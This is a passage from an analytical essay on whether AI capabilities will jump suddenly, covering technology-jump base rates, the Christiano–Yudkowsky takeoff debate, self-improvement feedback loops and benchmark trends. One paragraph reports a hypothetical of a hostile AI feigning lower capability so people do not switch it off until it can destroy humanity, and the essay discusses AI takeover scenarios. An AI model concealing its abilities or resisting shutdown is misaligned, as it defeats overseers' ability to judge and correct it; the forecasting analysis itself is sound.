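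Sempere then guessed that a thorough investigation would confirm a third of those 12 as large and robust. That leaves 4 out of 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to about 10. For technologies that do jump, he estimated the chance of a jump at about 1 percent a year, based on how long they had taken to jump since 1750 or since work on them began. Multiplying the two gives about 0.1 percent a year for a technology chosen at random. AI Impacts has the same figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Sempere's figure depends on his guess of one third.

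He suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many of them, and he relied on quick judgments where AI Impacts had collected data. But he also thought AI Impacts excluded real jumps by insisting on a clear trend. He was surprised that it did not count the fall in book prices after the European printing press as a jump. AI Impacts had found that prices fell sharply, but an earlier fall of similar size, apparently from the switch from parchment to paper, made the later one less remarkable.

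In the comments, a researcher from AI Impacts explained that the survey's 32 percent and Sempere's 24 percent measure different things. For the survey, people suggested technologies they thought had jumped, and the researchers measured the promising ones. The 32 percent is the share of those that turned out to contain a large robust jump. Sempere's 24 percent is roughly the share of all technologies that look promising in the first place. Multiplying the two gives about 8 percent, the same as his own estimate.

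The commenter still thought this might be too high because Sempere's categories were broad. A field such as robotics contains many technologies, so it probably contains a jump somewhere even if each technology hardly ever jumps. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow categories, and found big jumps in 24 percent of each. The check is weak because it used only 50 technologies and relied on his own judgment of which were broad.

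The base rate therefore depends on what AI is compared to. If AI is like a whole field, the chance that it jumps at some point in its history might be 10 percent or more. The chance is lower for any single measure of AI's abilities. In a later discussion, another critic accepted Sempere's 24 percent as reasonable for a whole field but said the dispute is about a jump at the time when AI first reaches roughly human intelligence. A jump at that time is much less likely than a jump at some point in AI's history. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to about 30 percent, with a chance of 2 percent a year if it does jump, and admitted that he had not derived the adjustment in a principled way.

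### Whether the measures track power

Most of the jumps in the survey were in things that few people would compete over. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely they reflect the purpose of the activity. The length of a bridge span is a feature of the bridge, for example, while the cost-effectiveness of an explosive is close to its overall value. Sixteen of the 38 trends measured features of products, and these contained 73 of the 88 jumps, an average of 4.6 each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. The three trends closest to overall value had no jumps, but they were also the hardest to measure.

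This supports premise 3, because a group needs to improve at many things together to gain power. Sempere counted the transistor as a big jump, since the type invented in 1959 eventually made integrated circuits possible. But one of his critics cited data showing that the number of computations a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after.

Some measures can also hide an important change. One commenter complained that with enough old records and hindsight, a researcher can make almost any development look continuous. He suggested asking how the change looked to other large groups that had to respond to it. European ships gradually grew larger and better over centuries, but the Aztecs encountered the result all at once. This objection is serious for the argument about dominance, because a group could make steady progress in private and still confront everyone else with something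 they had never seen.

Technologies that start from nothing are also hard to judge. AI Impacts leaves them out, but Sempere counted the beginning of aviation as a big jump. His critic replied that few people had been working on flight and that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had little effect on anything people cared about. One way to handle these cases, as in the Atlantic crossing example, is to compare the new technology with whatever people already used for the same purpose. By that standard, the aeroplane was no improvement on the steamship in 1903 but was a very large one in 1919. The atomic bomb was far ahead of TNT from its first test.

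A jump can also be the start of faster progress. Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a group that jumps ahead may also progress faster afterwards than the old trend would suggest, at least until others take up the same discovery.

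## Is there reason to think AI will be an exception?

Christiano doubts that anything about intelligence makes jumps more likely, and expects AI to improve gradually, as most technologies have. Yudkowsky expects a jump more like the arrival of the atomic bomb. They debated the question in late 2021.

### Why a weaker version usually comes first

Hanson's view that useful tools need thousands of small insights from many builders helps explain why most progress is gradual. A technology with many parts can usually work fairly well before every part is ready. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The arquebus, which arrived by the fifteenth century, did more damage and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and was much less accurate. Muskets and rifles came later. Each of these inventions appeared fairly quickly, but guns as a whole improved gradually over centuries.

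Christiano argues that a group hoping to leap ahead would face rivals who already had something almost as good, because others would have had an incentive to build it first. Suppose a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he reasons, somebody could have spent half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, and earned six months of enormous profits. Similarly, if the final AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a slightly cheaper one would have brought a large military advantage some months before, and its owner could have used that to seize what the later project was building.

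This reasoning holds only if the weaker version is nearly as useful and enough people are looking for it. When few people work on a problem, one team can make several breakthroughs in a row before anyone else fills the gaps. The Wright brothers did this with wing shapes tested in a wind tunnel, a light engine and a method of control. Christiano agrees that leaping ahead is easier in fields where people have spent little. But he expects AI to be among the most crowded fields in history by the time it matters. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected the figure to reach trillions.

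Paul Christiano's argument leads him to predict a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. He also predicts that output will double over eight years before it first doubles in two. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a roughly one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, which would mean his prediction was wrong.

The test measures how widely people use AI as well as how capable it is. AI could improve smoothly without output doubling over four years if each generation were replaced before businesses had adopted it, or if the law kept AI out of most industries.

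### Yudkowsky's case for a threshold

Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay around 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone. He has said, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. Governments have to approve cars before people can use them, but an AI trying to destroy humanity wouldn't need approval. He also notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day. An AI that did it in an hour would make little difference, because testing and approval take up nearly all the time.

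An AI might also conceal what it can do. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a hostile AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it thinks it will need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If people would switch it off if they learned its plans, its best strategy is to pretend to be less capable for a year. During that year, AI would seem to contribute less to the economy than expected.

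In these cases progress is smooth but looks sudden from outside. Yudkowsky's larger claim is that AI capabilities will themselves improve suddenly. He agrees that every invention has precursors, but says they often have almost none of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, it could almost sustain one. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He says a slightly worse AI will exist, but it may not lead a company to spend $100 million on making it bigger.

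These examples show that a technology can lack a useful weaker predecessor, but the technology may itself be weak at first. Cryptocurrency was still small and hard to use in 2010, and the Wrights' aeroplane was slow. Even the reactor, which Yudkowsky uses to show how sharp a threshold can be, began working in December 1942, more than two and a half years before the first atomic bomb exploded. To dominate, a small group would have to gain usable power from crossing the threshold before others could cross it too.

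Yudkowsky also doubts that smooth trends help with prediction, because nobody knows where on them the important abilities lie. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, even though each increase takes one year. Christiano responded by offering to predict gradual progress in the money AI earns, the jobs it does or its scores on any existing test, and he invited Yudkowsky to propose another measure if those were the wrong ones.

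Yudkowsky is right that a smooth trend in AI capability can give poor warning of its effects. But if the trend is public and several groups are keeping up with it, the others will soon follow the first to the level where those effects appear. A hidden threshold of this kind makes AI's effects sudden for everyone, and it favours a single group only if that group is far enough ahead when it crosses the threshold.

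After the exchange, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's scenario a 69 percent chance, about 4 percentage points less than before. In a small survey that used a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

### Humans and other apes

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that intelligence has a threshold is evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals with larger brains had somewhat better memories or a few more instincts. Then one lineage developed language, mathematics and eventually spacecraft. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to a species that could conquer the world. AI companies might likewise make their models a hundred times larger every few years and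 get ordinary improvements each time, except for one increase that produces a far larger gain in capability.

There were intermediate species, such as *Homo erectus*, which probably had language but not mathematics and spread across most of the Old World. Still, humans and chimpanzees separated only about 7 million years ago, and Astral Codex Ten starts the comparison in the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago. The same fraction of AI research's roughly seventy-year history is about one year. Astral Codex Ten calls the comparison forced, but if it held, an AI as able as a chimpanzee would come only about a year before one as able as a human. The chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

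Christiano admits that the example is awkward for him. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make tools, so a small change could make them far better at both. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, its sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such easy improvements early.

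AI Impacts makes the same objection and adds that humans may owe much of their success to groups. Language let people pass on what they learned, and a species that accumulates knowledge can become powerful without its individual members being vastly cleverer. AI Impacts also points out that, under Christiano's explanation, evolution could have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse at everything, if it had been selecting for human-like success. Such creatures would be the useful weaker version that Yudkowsky says is missing.

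Yudkowsky replied that the example shows what is possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Humans can build nuclear plants because brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to work on almost any problem. Relatively few genetic changes separate these brains from a chimpanzee's. So there is at least one design in which a small addition makes a mind far more general, and AI researchers might come across another.

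A version of the argument compares people with each other. John von Neumann's brain was about as big as anyone else's, but he was vastly better than most people at mathematics and physics. Christiano again replies that evolution was not selecting for this ability, but concedes that the reply is a bit weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. AI Impacts adds that if larger brains explain such differences, running an AI on more hardware might bring disproportionate gains. But developers can buy hardware at any time, so if more of it helped that much, they would probably be using a lot of it long before AI reached human level.

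Some readers may find it hard to give this evidence much weight in either direction, since evolution has produced only one species like ours. Astral Codex Ten concludes that it shouldn't count for much. Still, AI researchers may be neglecting some ability, much as evolution didn't select for the ability to do science. This would be less surprising for an ability that nobody yet knows how to measure or sell than for one with obvious commercial value.

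### A single algorithm

A jump would also be likely if intelligence depends on one simple idea that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts gives some reasons people believe this. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly. The mental moves needed to play the board game Go might be nearly all that many other kinds of thinking require. Perhaps today's learning methods are already the simple idea and need only more hardware and some adjustment. That last possibility would make a jump from a new insight less likely, because the remaining work would be building or buying more computers, which usually happens gradually.

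AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps. To be persuaded, it would need strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

A reader of Christiano's essay suggested where to look for that evidence. For some problems, the only known method is slow, and the number of steps it needs rises steeply with the size of the problem, until somebody finds a fundamentally faster one. For example, a simple method may need about a trillion steps to sort a list of a million items, while a good one needs about 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer. If the last missing piece of AI were a problem of this type, finding the better method could bring a huge improvement at once. Christiano said that he knew of no such case with a large economic effect, that even one would make him more sympathetic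 to a fast takeoff, and that if they were common he would probably change his view a lot. The reader could offer only an unpublished result in a narrow field. He thought such improvements were fairly common in problems that very few people care about and rare in those that many people work on, which fits Christiano's view about crowded fields.

### Cheap copies and strong first versions

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so once a company has trained one, it could use the same computers to run a very large number of copies at little extra cost. The world might go from having no human-level AI to having millions of copies within days.

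AI Impacts thinks this argument rests on a confusion. All software is cheap to copy, but a new audio player doesn't transform the world, because it replaces a slightly worse one that people already have. A new AI system would likewise replace copies of a slightly worse one. Copying can make an existing jump more consequential, but it doesn't create a jump by itself. However, cheap copying does remove a common delay. A new drug usually takes years to reach most of the patients who need it, so even a sudden improvement in medicine affects people's health gradually. If an AI were far better than its predecessor, cheap copying would let its owner use the whole advantage almost at once.

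New technologies also sometimes start at a high level on some measure. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build smaller ones first. The first general AI might also start high on something that matters. AI Impacts answers that anything important enough to transform the economy would also show up in a broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. To start high on such a measure, AI would have to be much better than every existing way of making money, and AI Impacts knows of no general pattern in which technologies that later became important started that way.

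A related argument is that an AI must match people at every part of a job before it can replace them, and by then it will be far better than they are at some parts. For example, a car that is safe enough to drive itself everywhere might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. It adds that new technology can usually help people with part of a job before it takes over the rest, so people can use its strengths earlier.

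### The feedback loop

The argument that AI might improve itself is different, because it concerns how the pace of progress could change. AI Impacts did not find it convincing, because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate the world.

The weakness of this reply is that most feedback loops are unimportant because of what they increase. When a person leans too far back in a chair, the loop increases only the chair's tilt, and it ends when the chair hits the floor. A loop that increased an AI's intelligence a thousandfold before it ended would have a much larger effect. On the other hand, people have been using better ideas and equipment to invent still better ones for centuries, slowly enough for the world to adjust.

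So we need to know how strong the loop is. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Elon Musk replacing his brain with a computer that works the same way but can be rewritten. Suppose he takes a year to find an improvement that raises his IQ by one point. The next one might take longer, because he has already made the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. Progress speeds up only if each improvement increases his ability to find the next one by more than it increases the difficulty of finding it.

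Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, the number of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of the software's efficiency takes a year. Each doubling lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second will take nine months and the third a little under seven. If each takes three times as much, the second will take eighteen months and the third twenty-seven. The AI is improving itself in both cases, but in the second its progress slows because the research required grows faster than its capacity to do it.

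The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The second case shows why it might not. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and state precisely when progress would accelerate. They measure software progress by how little computing power developers need to train an AI of a given ability. For an AI as good as the 2019 language model GPT-2, that requirement had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

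Better software affects further progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next discovery is, and it produces more able AI, which helps with the research. Economists measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. The total strength of the loop, E, is then:

E = a + b × c

Here a is the direct effect of existing software on the amount of progress each year, b is the effect of software on AI's ability, and c is the effect of AI's ability on the amount of progress each year. If E is below 1, the growth rate falls as the software improves. If E is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If E is above 1, growth accelerates even when the company adds no more researchers or chips.

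Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.8. If c is 0.5, then E is 0.9, and progress will slow down unless the company adds more people or computers. If AI becomes more useful in research and c rises to 0.7, E becomes 1.06 and progress accelerates by itself. In other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so they have needed ever more research to keep growing at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms reach the same conclusion when they leave out AI's own contribution to the research.

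### Fast without a jump

Suppose the condition holds, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient in about 45 months, instead of the ten years they would have taken at the original pace of one a year. The next doubling takes about three weeks, and in this simple model efficiency would become infinite after 48 months, which is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion. Yet no doubling comes more than three months sooner than it would have at the pace of the one before, so the loop produces enormous change without any large jump from one step to the next.

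Christiano accepts that AI will lead to runaway growth, but argues that before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and before that, one that helps a little. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on researcher Tom Davidson's work, describes this path. Early systems help programmers write code, later ones help choose the settings for an experiment, and eventually AI does nearly all the research. The early stages take slightly less time than expected and the later ones much less. This kind of takeoff is called "slow", but it can still be very fast.

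Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't behave smoothly. A nuclear reactor in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones behaves very differently from one in which it leads to 1.001. He is right about the end result, but the difference takes many rounds to become large. Starting from one neutron, the first reactor produces about 95 in total over a hundred rounds, and the second about 105. After ten thousand rounds, the totals are about 1,000 and 22 million. A round in a reactor lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so the change seems instantaneous. If a round of AI improvement took a month, a hundred rounds would take more than eight years.

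The disagreement is therefore partly about how long a round takes. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it. He reasons that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time on the scale of evolution. He also asks why hardware should keep improving at the old pace once AI does the research. Chips used to double in density about every year and a half. If the researchers thought a million times faster and thinking were the only constraint, the doubling time would shrink to about 47 seconds. But chips also have to be manufactured and tested, and those steps would soon limit the speed of progress.

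The loop could also start suddenly if AI were useless for research until it could do all of it. Astral Codex Ten calls this implausible, because in some laboratories interns probably do most of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. An AI could likewise do two thirds of the work before it could do all of it.

How much partial automation smooths AI progress depends on the work still left to people. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the last 10 percent at their old speed, research goes ten times as fast. At 99 percent, it goes a hundred times as fast. Once AI does the last 1 percent too, people no longer limit the pace. The pace therefore rises gradually if the automated share does, but jumps if AI goes straight from 90 percent to 100. Christiano expects people to be adding only modestly to the output by the time AI replaces them. That would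 be less likely if AI could not help at all with some task until late on, such as choosing which research questions are worth pursuing.

### How strong the loop is now

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates software progress once AI does the research, with the number of chips held constant. It assumes that half of recent AI progress has come from more computing power and half from better software. Software would therefore have to improve twice as fast as before to keep AI progressing at its old rate. Research in the simulation depends on thinking, which grows in proportion to the quality of the software, and on computing power for experiments, which stays the same.

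This is close to the situation that matters for a small group, which might be able to improve its own software in secret but would have trouble buying most of the world's chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) had earlier estimated the returns to software research and argued that they could be high enough for progress to accelerate. The later simulation does not independently confirm their argument, because both studies draw heavily on one set of estimates published in 2024, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges.

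Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop's current strength. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI model's results on many tests into a single score. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they calculated that each point has added around 9 percent since coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs largely on their own) came into use. They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration now, but they think the effect has been growing and could cross the threshold soon.

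Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of about 0.6. This is much like Yudkowsky's k, the amount of further improvement that each improvement brings. At 0.6, the loop would eventually multiply each gain from outside, such as hiring more researchers, by 2.5, and at 0.9 it would multiply it by ten. So a loop can greatly speed up progress well before it can run by itself. It would pass through these values on the way to 1, which would give people inside the company some warning, unless AI's usefulness in research rises very abruptly.

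Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the estimate is rough. It depends partly on how much software progress a company gets for a given increase in research effort, which nobody outside the companies knows well. Published estimates of software progress range from about 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year. Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on staff and the rest on computing, and each year its staff grows 2.5-fold and its computing 3.3-fold. Its total research effort then grows about threefold a year. If its software also improves threefold a year, a 1 percent increase in effort brings about 1 percent more progress, but if the software improves tenfold, the same increase brings about 2 percent more. Other things being equal, doubling this return would halve the 15 percent threshold.

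The loop may also weaken as it speeds up. AI researchers who think faster will want to run more experiments, and experiments already use most of the computing power. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other preparatory work, and the rest for the final training of its models. If ideas are worth little until tested, a fixed supply of chips will hold back even very many AI researchers. One attempt to measure how far extra labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

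AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts that later run out. Suppose training an AI requires two processes that cost the same, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if they reduced its cost to nothing, the whole would be only twice as efficient. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A group that had such a spurt in private would gain far less than the thousandfold increase it might need to match the rest of the world.

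A loop could keep running without giving its owner much power. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities that help with AI research from broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as making a program run faster. It might become superhuman at finding better algorithms without improving nearly as much at negotiating, running factories or planning military operations. A group would need many of these broader abilities to dominate the world, even though the loop can run without them.

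In another feedback loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening in individual AI companies. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop within AI research. A group that relies on these economic loops also cannot grow in isolation, because it must sell products and buy from suppliers.

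Better estimates would require information that only the AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide their research spending between people, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

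## Has AI progress so far come in steps or in jumps?

Outsiders don't have those figures, but they can look for jumps in AI test scores. The broadest record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

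### The step in September 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI Impacts' method gives the size of the step:

1. The record rose from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024), or about 3.0 points a year.
2. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 135.8, which is 5.8 points more.
3. At 3.0 points a year, 5.8 points would have taken about 1.9 years.
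4. Twelve weeks had passed since the previous record, which leaves a jump of about 1.7 years.

OpenAI released a smaller model, o1-mini, on the same day as o1-preview. It scored slightly higher, a jump of 2.0 years. In an older edition of the index, o1-preview's jump is 1.4 years. All of these jumps are far below the ten-year minimum for what AI Impacts calls a moderate jump.

Even 1.7 years may be an overestimate. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, so the record hardly moved for most of the period used to calculate the earlier trend. Epoch's line through all the record-setting non-reasoning models up to February 2025 rises 6 points a year, and o1-preview is only about half a year ahead of it. Non-reasoning models also caught up quickly. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 six weeks after o1-preview, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025.

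The index may contain an earlier step. In Epoch AI's extended data, GPT-3.5 beat the previous record by nearly nine points in March 2022, less than seven weeks after another model had set it. But few benchmarks cover models that old. The plausible range is 18 points wide for GPT-3.5 and 33 points wide for the previous record holder, so there may have been no step.

The index also has no natural unit. *General capability*, an essay on the difficulty of measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Premise 2 needs a measure of how many times stronger a group has become, and we can't convert points into one.

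The ten-year threshold is very high for a field that moves this fast. At 3 points a year, a single model would have to beat the record by 30 points, when the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 36. At the more recent rate of 14 points a year, the margin would have to be 140 points. A few years of data without such a jump is therefore little evidence about whether AI could make a smaller jump that still matters.

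### Faster progress without a large jump

If AI capability jumps and then returns to its old pace of improvement, it stays the same number of years ahead of the old trend, whereas a faster pace puts it further ahead every year. There has been some of both since 2024, but the faster pace has mattered more.

Epoch first looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the record scores. In the best fit, the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. The increase is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain and may be anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. The method also required the two lines to meet, so it could not have detected a jump.

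Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement. It compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted scores not used to fit it. On three of four measures, a pair of lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Epoch's latest trend lines show how much the jump and the faster pace each contributed. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the old line, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. It then rose by 14 points a year instead of 6, so within about seven months the faster pace had added more than the jump. By June 2026 the record was 162.5, which the old line would not have reached until about 2029. Most of that gain of about three years came from many small advances. After OpenAI's o1 in December 2024,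 no new record up to June 2026 beat the last by more than about 3 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new pace.

The change may have been more gradual than a fit of two straight lines implies. Epoch AI cautions that real accelerations might be more continuous, and several smoothly rising curves also fit the data well. The acceleration also may not have occurred across all skills. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. Scores rose at a steady rate throughout on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

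### A second acceleration, inside one company

Progress may have sped up again since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the study's main result, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

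The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the feedback loop is already speeding up progress, but gradually.

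The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who had seen only Anthropic's public models could have argued that this acceleration was a single step, at a model called Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. When the company's unreleased models are included, the scores rise faster throughout. A company that improves steadily in private can therefore appear to jump if it releases only some of its models.

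Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, out of concern that it could help other developers move faster.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Scores on single benchmarks often rise much more abruptly than the index. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model has to figure out for itself how unfamiliar game-like environments work. Humans can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 percent. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same conditions.

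We can't express this as years of progress, because the test was only six months old and the scores started near zero. But the same models didn't jump ahead on every test. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 on Epoch's index, slightly below the record from the month before. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

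Part of the explanation is that a test can only register improvement near its own level of difficulty. Epoch's mathematics index, one of the four measures in its 2026 study, uses a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1, all the questions are equally hard, and a model starts five units below their difficulty. If its ability rises by one unit a month, its monthly scores will be 0.7, 1.8, 4.7, 12, 27, 50 and 73 percent. The model seems to make almost no progress for three months and then to improve rapidly.

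The same formula can convert the ARC-AGI-3 scores back into ability. The best model gained about 4.5 units in the four months to late July and about 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. This calculation is rough because it uses only three scores, on tasks that surely differ in difficulty, but the scores are compatible with fast, steady improvement.

Researchers had a similar dispute about language models. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced many of these jumps. For example, suppose a model must get all ten digits of a sum right to earn any credit. If it gets each digit right 80 percent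 of the time, it will solve about 11 percent of the sums. At 90 percent per digit it will solve about 35 percent, and at 99 percent about 90 percent. With partial credit for each correct digit, the improvement looks gradual.

Scoring does not seem to explain every apparent jump. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, the models stayed near chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring.

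Some outcomes that matter are pass or fail. A ten-step cyberattack gives the attacker nothing if one step fails, so an AI that becomes slightly more reliable at each step may become far more useful to its owner. Giving partial credit for each completed step would make the AI's progress look smooth, but its effects would be just as sudden. Yudkowsky makes the similar point that a smooth trend in capability can have consequences that are not smooth.

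### Task horizons

METR's measure avoids the problem of arbitrary units. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. In the METR data that Epoch used, the horizon was 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024, 39 minutes for o1 that December and 91 minutes for o3 the following April. Epoch found that growth in horizons sped up by about 40 percent in October 2024.

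A ten-year jump would be enormous on this measure too. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so ten years of progress at that rate would be about 17 doublings, an increase of more than 100,000 times. The next model after one that could do one-hour tasks would have to do tasks that take a person about 70 working years.

METR can no longer measure the best models well. To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too long for the model, and people to do them so it knows how long they take. In 2026 METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting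 harder to measure*. If the horizon jumped from 20 hours to 200, METR's current tasks could not show how large the jump was.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says that two models from 2026 exceeded its trend for cyber abilities. That could be a jump or the start of a faster trend. Only later models can show which, because they would improve at the old pace after a jump but keep moving further above the old trend if progress had sped up.

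### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Before language models, the most debated case was the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, years earlier than many people had expected. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that AI progress comes in jumps, and he and Christiano went through the numbers in a 2021 debate.

Christiano thought the first AlphaGo was close to the existing trend in the strength of Go programs. From 1980 to 2015, they had improved by about one stone (the unit players use for handicaps) a year. That version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs from about four years earlier, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play.

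AlphaZero, a later system that learned by playing against itself, was much further ahead of the trend. By DeepMind's figures, it was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead. Christiano attributed at least two of those years to extra computing power during play and thought that games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength. He first reduced the figure to between seven and nine years, but his final best guess was about ten.

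By Christiano's estimate, Go may have reached the ten-year threshold. But he was comparing AlphaZero with programs from 2012, and several versions of AlphaGo came in between, so no single advance was that large. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked a measure in hindsight that made the earlier progress look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph he used dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

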